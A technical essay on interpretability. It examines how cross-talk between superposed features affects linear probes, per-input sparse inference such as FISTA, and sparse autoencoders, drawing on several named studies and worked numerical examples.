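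Three features in a plane are enough to show how a linear probe fails. Their writing directions, a1, a2 and a3, are 120 degrees apart. a1 has length 2 and the others have length 1, so a1/2 + a2 + a3 = 0. In training, feature 1 occurs with feature 2, and feature 2 occurs with feature 3. A reading direction perpendicular to a2 then gives f1 on the first pair and −f3/2 on the second, so a probe with a threshold of 0.5 detects feature 1 without error in training.

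When features 1 and 3 occur together for the first time, the same reading is f1 − f3/2. If both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reading falls below 0.5 on half the inputs where feature 1 is above 0.5. A monitor that used 0.5 as its threshold would miss those inputs, though its accuracy would be 75% because it would raise no false alarms. The three pairs of features occupy separate sectors of the plane, so a method that first identifies the sector can still recover both values exactly from the activation.

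### Solving for the active features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues' main nonlinear reader is FISTA, a standard algorithm from 2009. For each activation h, it looks for the feature values that minimise

½ |h − (f_1 a_1 + … + f_m a_m)|² + λ (|f_1| + … + |f_m|)

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction of the activation. The second penalises large values and pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly. FISTA works as follows:

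1. Start with every feature at 0.
2. Rebuild the activation from the current estimates and subtract the result from the real one. The remainder is what the estimates don't yet explain.
3. Take the inner product of the remainder with each writing direction, and change each feature's estimate by a fixed fraction of the result.
4. Move every estimate towards 0 by a small fixed amount, stopping at 0.
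5. Go back to step 2, usually 100 to 300 times. To save time, FISTA also carries each change a little further in the direction of the previous one.

With the earlier directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), feature 2 on its own produces the activation (0.6, 0.8). The inner products in the first round are 0.6, 1 and 0.8. A linear reader that used the writing directions would stop there and output nonzero values for all three features. With λ = 0.1 and a fraction of one half, the first round of FISTA leaves 0.25, 0.45 and 0.35. In later rounds, feature 2 accounts for more of the activation and the other two shrink. After about 50 rounds, even without the time-saving step, only feature 2 is left, at a value close to 0.9 rather than 1 because of the penalty.

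Matching pursuit is quicker and cruder. It picks the direction with the largest inner product, subtracts that feature's contribution and repeats the search on the remainder. Here it finds feature 2 in one round. But it doesn't correct earlier values. If feature 1 has the value 1 and feature 2 has the value 0.5, it first gives feature 1 the value 1.3, because cross-talk adds 0.5 × 0.6. The remainder is (0, 0.4), which fits feature 3 best, so it gives feature 3 the value 0.4 and misses feature 2. FISTA adjusts all the values together and, with a small penalty, gets close to the true 1 and 0.5.

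### Swapping the encoder

Given the true directions, FISTA was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, with from 50 to 10,000 features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call this method the oracle, since nobody has the true directions of a real model. In separate tests with up to 200 features, recovery became nearly perfect once the layer had about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions. If the constant of 2 also held for a million features (m) with 100 active (k), nonlinear recovery would need about 1,840 dimensions, less than half of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096.

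Linear probes did worse. With up to 500 features, they were about 83% accurate on new combinations. DL-FISTA, which learns the directions by alternating between FISTA and small corrections to the dictionary, reached 92%. Probing a sparse autoencoder's latents gave no consistent advantage over probing the activations directly.

How badly the linear probes failed depends on the measure. With 10,000 features, the predictions of a linear regression trained on the true values had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those values, but their AUROC for the label was still about 0.93. A linear probe can detect one feature even when the features' values are mostly unrecoverable, as in the earlier example of a million features.

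Barin-Pacela and colleagues then tried to find out which half of the autoencoder was failing. They kept its dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. To score the results, they paired each estimated feature with a true one and averaged the correlations, so that 1 means perfect recovery apart from order and scale. Typical scores at the smaller sizes were:

| Directions | Inference | Average correlation with the true features |
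|---|---|---|
| Learned by the autoencoder | Its own encoder | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by the autoencoder | FISTA | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by DL-FISTA | FISTA | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| True | FISTA | 0.95 or more |

Improving the inference barely helped when the directions stayed the same, but improving the directions helped a great deal, even with the original inference. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to the directions. With 5,000 features, the autoencoders' decoder columns had average cosines of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true directions. Correcting the columns' lengths made no difference, so the error was in their directions.

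This result may not be general, because the comparison across sizes used 5,000 training examples with ten active features each. With 5,000 features, each one was active in only about ten examples, and DL-FISTA also failed to learn the directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested larger training sets, but with only 100 features. In those tests, DL-FISTA's score rose from about 0.5 with 100 examples to 0.98 with 1,000, while ReLU and TopK autoencoders levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000. More data might still have helped the larger autoencoders.

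The ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders weren't sparse either. In the small setting, they activated about 90% of their latents when only 10% of the features were active. Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations if they can use nearly all their latents, so little pushed these autoencoders towards the true directions.

TopK autoencoders, which have sparsity built in, did much better with 100 features. Their decoder columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true directions, and FISTA with that dictionary scored about 0.87. The encoder did far worse with the same kind of dictionary. Only about half of the latents it activated were correct, and its score never exceeded about 0.45 in the training-size experiment. The encoder seems to have been the larger problem here, though the comparison is rough because the scores come from different experiments.

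The results for TopK with more features are less clear. Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that its advantage disappears at scale, yet they report in a caption that its cosine is above 0.9 at every size. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 features, 20 of them active on average, in 100 dimensions. A TopK autoencoder recovered nearly all the directions when every feature was equally common. Three other designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. So an autoencoder can learn thousands of directions correctly, depending on its design and the data.

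### What the one-step encoder loses

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that no encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinear step can recover every sparse combination exactly, even where FISTA-like methods can. The shortfall is called the amortisation gap because training the encoder once replaces a separate optimisation for each input.

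If features i and j are both active, a ReLU encoder's reading of feature i, when positive, is f_i (b_i · a_i) + f_j (b_i · a_j), plus a constant. For this to equal f_i whatever the two values are, the constant must be 0, b_i · a_i must be 1, and b_i · a_j must be 0. The same holds for every pair, so exact readout requires the full table of products to be the identity matrix, which is impossible with more features than dimensions. The problem disappears if only one feature is active at a time, because the ReLU can remove negative cross-talk from the readings of absent features.

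The proof rules out exact recovery, but the errors could still be tiny. To measure them, O'Neill and colleagues packed 16 features into 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They fixed the dictionary at its true value and trained only the encoder. An encoder with an extra layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and solving for each input separately scored highest. The gap was wider in a larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

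When the autoencoder had to learn its own dictionary, solving for each input's feature values afterwards made little difference. This agrees with the result of Barin-Pacela and colleagues' swap. Good inference helps little when the directions are bad, so we can't tell from the swap how much a one-step encoder would lose with good directions.

Separating the two explanations takes all four combinations of directions and inference, in one setting:

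| | One-step encoder | Solving for each input |
|---|---|---|
| True directions | Tested by O'Neill and colleagues: clearly below the best | Tested by Barin-Pacela and colleagues: nearly perfect |
| Learned directions | Tested by both: poor | Tested by both: usually little better |

Nobody in these studies has filled in the whole table with enough training data and tested it on new combinations, but we can estimate the missing result for Barin-Pacela and colleagues' 100 features in 47 dimensions. If a reader uses the true writing directions, the cross-talk on an absent feature has a standard deviation of about 0.27. A threshold at that level would find about seven of the ten active features and raise about 14 false alarms. A trained encoder could do somewhat better, but correct directions wouldn't be enough to identify the active features reliably in a layer this narrow.

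New combinations of features are a further problem for any trained encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to the autoencoder in their three-feature example. Its readings became almost perfect on familiar pairs, but it assigned every point from the new pair to a combination from the training data. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the amortisation gap closes only if an encoder is both flexible enough and trained well enough. The extra layer made this encoder flexible enough, but its training data lacked the new pair. FISTA avoids this problem once it has a dictionary, because it solves each input from scratch.

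### Vompa's simulations

Vompa tested one-step readers on a larger scale, reading each feature with its own true writing direction. The simulations covered 512 to 4,096 features in 64 to 512 dimensions, with 2 to 24 features active and 40,000 trials for each setting. Vompa counted a trial as a failure if its largest error exceeded a set limit, and compared the failure rate with the rate predicted by treating cross-talk as normally distributed. To limit the effect of chance, he compared only settings with at least 100 failures, a failure rate of 0.25% or more.

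The formula's prediction became more accurate as failures became rarer, and a usable reader must fail rarely. This supports the calculations behind the earlier tables for a million features. The simulated data met the formula's assumptions, so the experiment tested only the formula and not those assumptions.

Vompa also built an autoencoder that corrects its first estimate, called IHT-SAE after iterative hard thresholding. It starts with the output of an ordinary TopK encoder. Each round then reconstructs the activation, takes the inner product of the reconstruction error with every decoder column, adjusts all the latents by a learned fraction of the result, and keeps only the k largest. A round takes about as much computation as running the original autoencoder once. IHT-SAE can use any number of rounds, whereas an autoencoder based on matching pursuit needs about one for each active feature,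 so the user has to know roughly how many features are active.

On 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, this refinement identified active features better than a one-step TopK encoder did. Vompa trained each autoencoder on about 10 million examples, which suggests that encoding in a single step makes identification less accurate even when training data is plentiful. But each autoencoder learned its own dictionary, so some of the improvement may have come from better directions. Testing this would require a fixed dictionary.

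Another test in Vompa changed the activations and kept the reader fixed. If cross-talk lowers a feature's reading from 1 to 0, writing the feature with a value of 2 brings the reading back up to 1. That also changes the cross-talk on every other feature, so Vompa used an optimiser to choose all the active values together. One-step readers then separated active from inactive features better. A trained network could in principle do something similar and make its features easier to read than they would be in random sums, but Vompa doesn't show that any language model does this.

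### A matching direction that never fires

A latent's decoder direction can closely match a feature's direction even if the latent doesn't respond to that feature. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions. The network kept the 22 most important features and dropped the rest. Bal then trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on the network's activations, and counted a feature as recovered if its absolute cosine with some decoder column was at least 0.90.

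In the best autoencoder, all 22 features passed. Bal then presented each feature alone, 500 times, and switched off the matching latent to measure the effect on the network's output. For two features, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, the output did not change because the matching latents had never been active.

Both belonged to pairs that the network had stored in opposite directions, like f1 and f2 in the earlier example h = f1 − f2. The autoencoder had learned one latent for each pair. Since latents can't be negative, each latent fired for one feature in its pair and stayed at zero for the other. The sign of the cosine would have revealed the problem without any intervention. A projection onto the decoder column would also register the second feature, as a negative number. Only the latent value, which most SAE monitors use, loses the information.

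Bal's abstract gives a much higher rate of such inert features, 77%, for a deliberately poor autoencoder. This counts the best match for each of the 22 features, no matter how poor the match, and only about 11% of matches in that autoencoder passed the 0.90 threshold. In a later run with tighter controls, 3 of the 18 features that passed (17%) were inert. The rate in the good autoencoder was 9% in both runs.

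Bal also tried the method on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small. The true directions in that model are unknown, so he estimated them for 83 concepts, using eight prompts with each concept and eight without. Only seven of the estimated directions had a cosine of at least 0.5 with any decoder column. The latent never fired for one of those seven, but seven cases are too few to estimate a rate.

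### Per-sample inference on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues applied DL-FISTA to two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The eight tasks included identifying professions from biographies, the sentiment of product reviews and the language of parliamentary debates. For each task, they trained a logistic probe on the activations themselves, on a sparse autoencoder's latents, and on the feature values from DL-FISTA. The average accuracies over three runs were:

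| Model | Dictionary size | Probe on activations | Probe on SAE latents | Probe on DL-FISTA values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the TopK autoencoder on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. This is decent evidence that solving for each input's sparse code preserves more useful information than that autoencoder did. But DL-FISTA also learned its own dictionary, so it's unclear whether the gain came from the dictionary or the inference.

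DL-FISTA's advantage over ordinary probes is much smaller. It beat them on six of the eight Gemma datasets, but by only 0.17 points on average. The average difference on Pythia was also 0.17 points, or about 14 more correct answers out of 8,000, which is hardly more than the variation between runs. DL-FISTA takes hundreds of rounds for every activation, so few people would choose it as a detector based on these results.

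The tasks also don't test new combinations of concepts, which is where the synthetic probes failed. The training and test texts came from the same datasets, and no public natural-text benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues leave building one to future work. The practical argument for nonlinear readers is that they would keep working on new combinations, and this is still untested on language models.

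Other tests on real models rely on indirect measures. O'Neill and colleagues trained three kinds of encoder on GPT-2 small and had GPT-4o describe what each latent responded to. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the description to predict which new examples would activate the latent. Latents from an encoder with an extra layer were the most predictable, with a median score of 0.83 out of 1. The ordinary autoencoder scored about 0.6. A method that solves for the latents separately on each input scored about the same, though O'Neill and colleagues suspect they tuned that method poorly. The result is evidence against the worry that flexible encoders produce meaningless latents.

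Vompa measured how much a model's loss rose when autoencoder reconstructions replaced its activations. In Qwen3-4B, the increase was 0.100 with a TopK autoencoder. Four rounds of IHT refinement barely changed it, 16 rounds raised it to 0.132, and matching pursuit reduced it to 0.041. Vompa argues that matching pursuit works better because it removes the strongest features first, and a few features in language models are far stronger than the rest.

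However, a lower loss doesn't mean that matching pursuit found Qwen's features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) compared five kinds of autoencoder on synthetic activations. Matching pursuit reconstructed the activations best but matched the true features poorly. Packing the features into fewer dimensions improved its reconstructions but worsened its match with the features. The feature directions overlap more when they are packed this way, which gives a flexible method more ways to reconstruct an activation from the wrong features.

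### The experimenter's choices

Linear readout works far better on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data than on Barin-Pacela and colleagues'. Logistic probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged an F1 score of 0.974. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of active features detected, and a perfect score is 1. The best autoencoder scored about 0.88, but it had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so it had to leave out or merge most of them.

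The two studies differ in what they tested, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's probes never faced deliberately withheld combinations. But they also gave the features very different amounts of room:

| Setting | Features (m) | Dimensions (d) | Active (k) | Typical cross-talk, √(k/d) | 2k ln(m/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues, small | 16 | 8 | 3 | 0.61 | 10 |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues | 100 | 47 | 10 | 0.46 | 46 |
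| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.45 | 203 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, large | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 0.32 | 156 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.21 | 420 |
| Earlier example | 1,000,000 | 4,096 | 100 | 0.16 | 1,840 |

The cross-talk column assumes random directions and active features of equal strength. The last column gives the approximate width at which FISTA began to succeed in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests. Their 47-dimensional layer is almost exactly that wide, so nonlinear recovery is just possible there, but linear readers face severe cross-talk. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's layer is nearly twice as wide as the rule requires and has less than half the cross-talk. Linear probes are therefore unreliable if language models resemble the second row, but fairly reliable, at least on familiar data, if they resemble the fifth.

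No one knows which row is closer to a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know how to set the number of features, their correlations or their overlap to match one. Their data is more realistic than most, because some features are much rarer than others and specific features, such as a breed of dog, appear only when a more general one does. Strengthening the correlations improved the autoencoders' reconstructions but slightly lowered their F1 scores. O'Neill and colleagues used uncorrelated features and a constant number of active features in their main tests, and list both as limitations.

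Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an autoencoder design is unlikely to work on a real model if it fails even on synthetic data where the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction. That is a good reason to fix the design, but there could be exceptions. Their synthetic features are written along nearly random directions, whereas training might give features that often occur together directions that are easy to tell apart. Training might instead give such features similar directions, as with "December" and "Christmas", and synthetic data can't show which happens.

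## Cross-talk measured in sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to study real models to see how training arranges related features. The true writing directions in these models are unknown, so researchers use the learned dictionary of a sparse autoencoder as a substitute. They can compute the overlap between any two of its directions and record which latents are active together on real text. In synthetic experiments, they have to assume which features are active together.

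### Overlap, frequency and strength

Two latents with overlapping decoder columns interfere only on tokens where both are active. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore weight each overlap by how the latents are used. If w_i is latent i's decoder column, scaled to length one, and z_i is the latent's value, the effective interference between latents i and j is

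(w_i · w_j) × the average of z_i z_j over all tokens

That average is the share of tokens on which both latents are active, multiplied by the average product of their values on those tokens. Effective interference is therefore the overlap multiplied by these two quantities.

Suppose two latents overlap by 0.6 but are active together on only 0.1% of tokens, where the product of their values averages 4. Their effective interference is 0.0024. Another pair overlaps by only 0.05 but is active together on 20% of tokens, with the same average product. Its effective interference is 0.04, about 17 times as much.

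The definition comes from the average squared length of the SAE's reconstruction, which Costa and Tolooshams call its energy. It equals

[the sum over all i of the average of z_i²] + [the sum over all i and j other than i of their effective interference]

Latent values can't be negative, so each pair's interference has the same sign as its overlap. Two contributions reinforce each other when their interference is positive and partly cancel when it is negative. Neither sign is good or bad in itself. Costa and Tolooshams report the positive and negative totals separately, because two large totals can add up to nearly zero.

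### What the encoder picks up

Cross-talk in the latent values depends on how encoder directions overlap with decoder columns, so overlap between decoder columns need not cause it. If u_i is latent i's encoder direction and w_j is latent j's decoder column, latent j's contribution changes latent i's score by z_j (u_i · w_j). Costa and Tolooshams write the matrix of the dot products as WᵀD, where W holds the encoder directions and D the decoder columns. Unlike DᵀD, the matrix of overlaps between decoder columns, WᵀD need not be symmetric, so latent j can disturb latent i without being disturbed in return.

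If an SAE's decoder columns are the earlier directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and both latents should have the value 1, the activation is (1.6, 0.8). A tied encoder, which reads along the decoder columns, gives 1.6 for both latents, so the reconstruction is 60% too long. The SAE can correct this by adding a constant to each score, scaling the scores down, or untying the encoder so that it can learn its own directions.

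Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs of each kind on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open model with 768 dimensions. The dictionaries had 16,384 latents, of which about 40 were active per token. This table sets the readings of latent 1 in the two-latent example beside the variance that their TopK SAEs left unexplained:

| Encoder | Latent 1 when both should be 1 | Latent 1 when latent 2 rises to 2 | Variance unexplained on Pythia-160M |
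|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 1.6 | 2.2 | 11.8% |
| Tied, with a constant (−0.6) | 1 | 1.6 | 8.6% |
| Tied, with a scale (0.625) | 1 | 1.38 | 9.1% |
| Untied | 1 | 1 | 8.3% |

The constant and the scale remove only the average cross-talk, so the reading becomes wrong again when latent 2 changes. The untied encoder uses the reading direction (1, −0.75) and stays correct. In a real SAE, an untied encoder can correct for cross-talk only approximately, because each combination of active latents needs slightly different reading directions.

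The only other way to reduce cross-talk in a tied encoder without a constant is to move the decoder columns apart. Costa and Tolooshams prove that when only two latents are active on a token, a small training step reduces the overlap between their decoder columns, unless the two latents' contributions are identical. This effect applies only to latents that are active together.

The Pythia results fit this account. As the tied SAEs trained, decoder overlap across the whole dictionary rose but effective interference fell from its peak, so overlap alone would have been a misleading measure of interference. In the finished SAEs, latents that were often and strongly active together had nearly orthogonal decoder columns.

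With a constant, a scale or an untied encoder, many of these pairs had positive overlaps instead. The learned constants and scales were close to the values that would cancel the average cross-talk. In the untied SAEs, the columns of latents that were often active together had positive overlaps, while the products u_i · w_j for the same pairs stayed near zero. The absolute values of the positive and negative interference added up to roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction's energy, and the net interference was about 15–25%.

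Most published SAEs are untied. Costa and Tolooshams checked some that other researchers had trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and found that effective interference was generally higher than in their own SAEs. So the decoder columns of latents that are used together overlap a good deal, but the encoder kept most of that overlap out of the latent values, at least in the controlled runs.

### Projecting onto a decoder column

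Projecting activations onto a decoder column amounts to using a tied encoder, with no correction, on a dictionary trained with an untied one. Costa and Tolooshams didn't test such projections, but we can estimate the error from their figures.

The reconstruction's energy (its squared length) equals the sum, over active latents, of each latent's value times the reconstruction's projection onto that latent's decoder direction. If every projection equalled its latent's value, the energy would be the sum of the squared values. When net interference is 15–25% of the energy, the energy is 18–33% larger than that sum. Decoder projections therefore overstate active latents by about 18–33% on average, with strongly active latents weighted more heavily.

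At the midpoint of each range, positive overlaps add about 41% to the readings and negative overlaps subtract about 16%. These proportions change from token to token, so rescaling all the readings by the same factor would not remove the error.

Effective interference also leaves out the errors that matter most for detection. If latent i is silent, z_i is zero, so its effective interference with every other latent is zero too. But its decoder projection is still nonzero because the active latents contribute to it. If the columns were random and the 40 active latents all had the value 1, this cross-talk would have a standard deviation of √(40/768), or about 0.23. At a threshold of 0.5, around 230 silent latents would appear active on each token, compared with the 40 that are.

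Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe two latents in a large SAE for Pythia-160M, one that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". The cosine between their decoder columns is 0.74, but between their encoder directions it is only 0.21. In one sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, and both fired on only seven tokens. The latent values distinguish the two contexts, but a projection onto the first decoder column would be 0.74 on a possessive where only the second latent was active, with the value 1.

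### What decoder cosine tracks

The two columns in that pair are similar, and they have almost the same effect on the model's output. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations at tokens where neither latent was active, the resulting changes in output had a cosine of 0.94. Decoder cosine compares what two latents add to the activations, and is a much weaker indicator of when they fire.

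Across more than 600 SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that pairs of latents with more similar columns tended to have more similar written explanations, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.42. Among pairs with closely aligned columns, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one latent fired mostly at positions where the other also fired. Merging every pair with similar columns would therefore combine many latents that respond to different contexts.

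Decoder cosine also doesn't fully predict how latents influence each other. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied how one layer of Pythia-160M turns features into new ones. They looked for triples of a latent active before the layer, one in the output of the layer's MLP (its feed-forward part), and a target latent after the layer. They then removed the MLP latent's contribution and counted the effect as strong if the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

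Of 262,735 triples, 14.5% had a strong effect. The share was 70.2% among triples where the MLP latent and the target had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, so a high cosine helps predict a strong effect. But in 88% of the strong triples, neither of the two earlier latents had a cosine that high with the target. In Gemma-3-4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 top-ranked triples, the figure was 53.6%.

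A cut-off of 0.7 is strict, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. But even with a cut-off of 0.4, decoder cosine missed 62% of the strong Pythia triples. Droste and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier latent and the MLP latent act jointly.

Some of it may have a simpler cause. They measured the target by running the edited activation back through its encoder, so removing an MLP latent changes the target's score by the latent's value times the dot product of the target's encoder direction and the latent's decoder column. Decoder cosine instead uses the target's decoder column, which can point in quite a different direction.

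### Penalising overlap

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, reduced the overlap between an SAE's decoder columns by adding the squared overlaps to the training loss. Their theory assumes that each feature is read along its own writing direction, so every overlap becomes cross-talk. They prove that the average output error from deliberately changing one feature has an upper bound that grows with the mean squared overlap, which they call self-coherence.

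An example with 12 features in 8 dimensions illustrates the result. Random directions had a self-coherence of 0.138, a more orderly arrangement had 0.071, and nearly parallel directions had 0.855. The error was smaller when the directions overlapped less. By the formula given earlier, no arrangement of 12 directions in 8 dimensions can have a self-coherence below 0.045.

For the main experiment, Miller and colleagues took an SAE with 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B, trained it further with the penalty, and froze its decoder. They then inserted it into the model, so that everything passing through the middle layers went through the SAE, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems. In the finished model, they swapped one latent for another, such as "Mike" for "Paul", and checked whether the new word appeared in the answer:

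| Swapped concept | New word appears, no penalty | New word appears, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Men's first names | 62.2% | 74.9% |
| Animals | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| Locations | 60.0% | 56.4% |

The gain for names was substantial, and name swaps in Llama 3.2 1B showed the same trend. The gain for animals was small, and results for locations got slightly worse, though Miller and colleagues point out that answers to location problems often don't need to mention the place. After name swaps, the strongest penalty also kept the rest of the answer a little closer to the original, with 77.3% of the original words preserved in order, compared with 76.3% without a penalty. The two weaker penalties preserved a smaller share than no penalty did, so reducing overlap didn't steadily produce cleaner edits.

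Miller and colleagues judged the cost by accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems, which didn't change significantly, rather than by how well the SAE reconstructed activations. Costa and Tolooshams' results suggest that the reconstruction cost could be noticeable, since their tied TopK SAE, which also had to push columns apart, left 42% more variance unexplained than the untied one. The strongest penalty left only about two-thirds as many latents in use, so some of the reduction in interference may have come from representing fewer things. Because the model was retrained around the SAE, the experiment shows that a model can work with less overlap, but not that the original model's features had little overlap.

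### SAE latents against plain probes

An indirect test is whether SAE latents help to detect concepts. If each latent measured one feature more cleanly than the raw activation does, a classifier built on latents should need fewer examples and tolerate lower-quality ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another.

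Kantamneni and colleagues ran the last token's activation in Gemma-2-9B through a published SAE. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to those. They compared these SAE probes with ordinary methods applied to the raw activation, including logistic regression and small neural networks. To avoid choosing a winner with hindsight, they selected the method that did best on validation data, as a practitioner would, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test score.

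With SAE probes available and plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. SAE probes brought no average gain with as few as two training examples, or with classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%. They also had no advantage over logistic regression in a direct comparison on mislabelled data.

SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data, for example because it was in another language. In one such task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". The probe used eight latents, including one for mentions of living rooms but also one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on the changed data by 0.024. So part of the failure came from the classifier's choice of latents rather than from cross-talk inside the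 latent it needed.

The result also reflects more than cross-talk, because a plain probe can use everything in the activation, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes improved with more latents, and with SAEs that allowed more active latents per token, which suggests that lost information was a large part of the problem. Lost information could also explain Barin-Pacela and colleagues' later comparison on Gemma-2-2B, where probes on SAE latents were about one percentage point less accurate than plain probes. Both studies do show that putting an activation through an SAE hasn't made concepts easier to detect on average, so any reduction in cross-talk hasn't outweighed the losses.

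### Dictionaries that are partly random

High scores on SAE benchmarks don't settle the matter, since the nearly random SAEs mentioned earlier get them too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues built three such baselines. One had a random decoder that never changed during training. The second allowed each decoder column to move, but kept its cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. In the third, the encoder directions were random and fixed, and only the thresholds and the decoder could learn. For SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the headline comparison was:

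| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one attribute without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baselines are only partly random. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn useful reading directions, and both interpretability and concept detection depend on the latent values that the encoder produces. A decoder column with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of about 0.6 with another, learned direction. The scores therefore show that a latent can score well even when its decoder column is far from any feature's writing direction, not that trained SAEs learn nothing. This is another reason to test a decoder column before using it as a reader.

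A dictionary may also lack a latent for the feature. In a more realistic version of the synthetic test from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* described earlier, the rarest features appeared on about three inputs in a million and the most common on about 6%. The TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the directions, and three other designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them belonging to the most common features. All four still explained about 71% of the variance. If real SAEs behave the same way, a rare concept such as a particular kind of deception may have no latent of its own, and correcting for cross-talk would not create one.

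### Absorption

A latent can also fail to fire when its concept is present. In feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, a latent for a general concept doesn't fire on certain specific cases because more specific latents represent the concept in those cases.

Sparsity rewards this. Suppose "animal" has the writing direction (1, 0) and "dog" has (0, 1). A text about a cat produces (1, 0), and a text about a dog produces (1, 1), since a dog is also an animal. An SAE with the two true directions needs two active latents for the dog. It can manage with one if it learns the decoder columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), along with the encoder directions (1, −1) and (0, 1):

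| Text | "Animal" latent | "Dog" latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a cat | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| About a dog | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) |

The reconstruction is perfect, and only one latent is active on each text. But the "animal" latent does not fire on any text about dogs. Someone who named it after the texts on which it fires most strongly would probably call it "animals", and that label would not show that dogs are excluded.

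The two latents show no cross-talk when measured within this dictionary. Each encoder direction has a dot product of 1 with its own decoder column and 0 with the other, and effective interference is zero because the latents never fire together. But the "animal" encoder has a dot product of −1 with the true "dog" feature, which stops the "animal" latent from firing when "dog" is present.

Absorption also reverses the usual advice about decoder columns. Projecting onto the "animal" column, (1, 0), correctly gives 1 for both texts. A linear probe trained on examples of cats and dogs would find the same direction. Comparing a latent with such a probe can therefore help find absorption, since texts that the probe detects and the latent misses are candidates. Firing patterns alone are less conclusive. Zhang and Wang associate absorption with pairs of latents in which one fires mostly at positions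 where the other also fires, but the two latents in this example never fire on the same text.

### Features that need more than one direction

No single direction can fully read the days of the week from the circular arrangement mentioned earlier, even in a layer with no other features. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, projecting onto Monday's direction gives these readings:

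| Day | Reading |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1 |
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

The single-direction reading can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, however accurate it is. If all seven days are equally common, one direction captures half the variance in the circle and a second direction at right angles captures the other half. Together, the two readings identify the day.

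A linear detector for Monday alone still works with a threshold of about 0.81, halfway between Monday's reading and its neighbours'. But the circular arrangement makes the detector more sensitive to cross-talk from everything else in the layer, because an error of 0.19 is enough to cause a mistake, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary on-or-off feature.

An SAE might learn one latent for each day. The decoder columns of neighbouring days would then have a large overlap of 0.62, but their effective interference would be close to zero because a token rarely names two days at once. Tuesday's reading of 0.62 on the Monday direction counts as cross-talk if Monday and Tuesday are described as two features, but if the week is described as one two-dimensional feature, the reading reflects Tuesday's position on the circle.

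### How much depends on the dictionary

Every measurement made with an SAE depends on the dictionary it learned. If two latents with overlapping columns are always active together, another SAE might merge them into one, and their interference would disappear from the totals even though the model hadn't changed. Features without a latent are also missing from the table of encoder–decoder products. Their effects end up in the SAE's reconstruction error or in the values of other latents. Costa and Tolooshams say that effective interference describes a learned dictionary, not the interactions between the model's true features.

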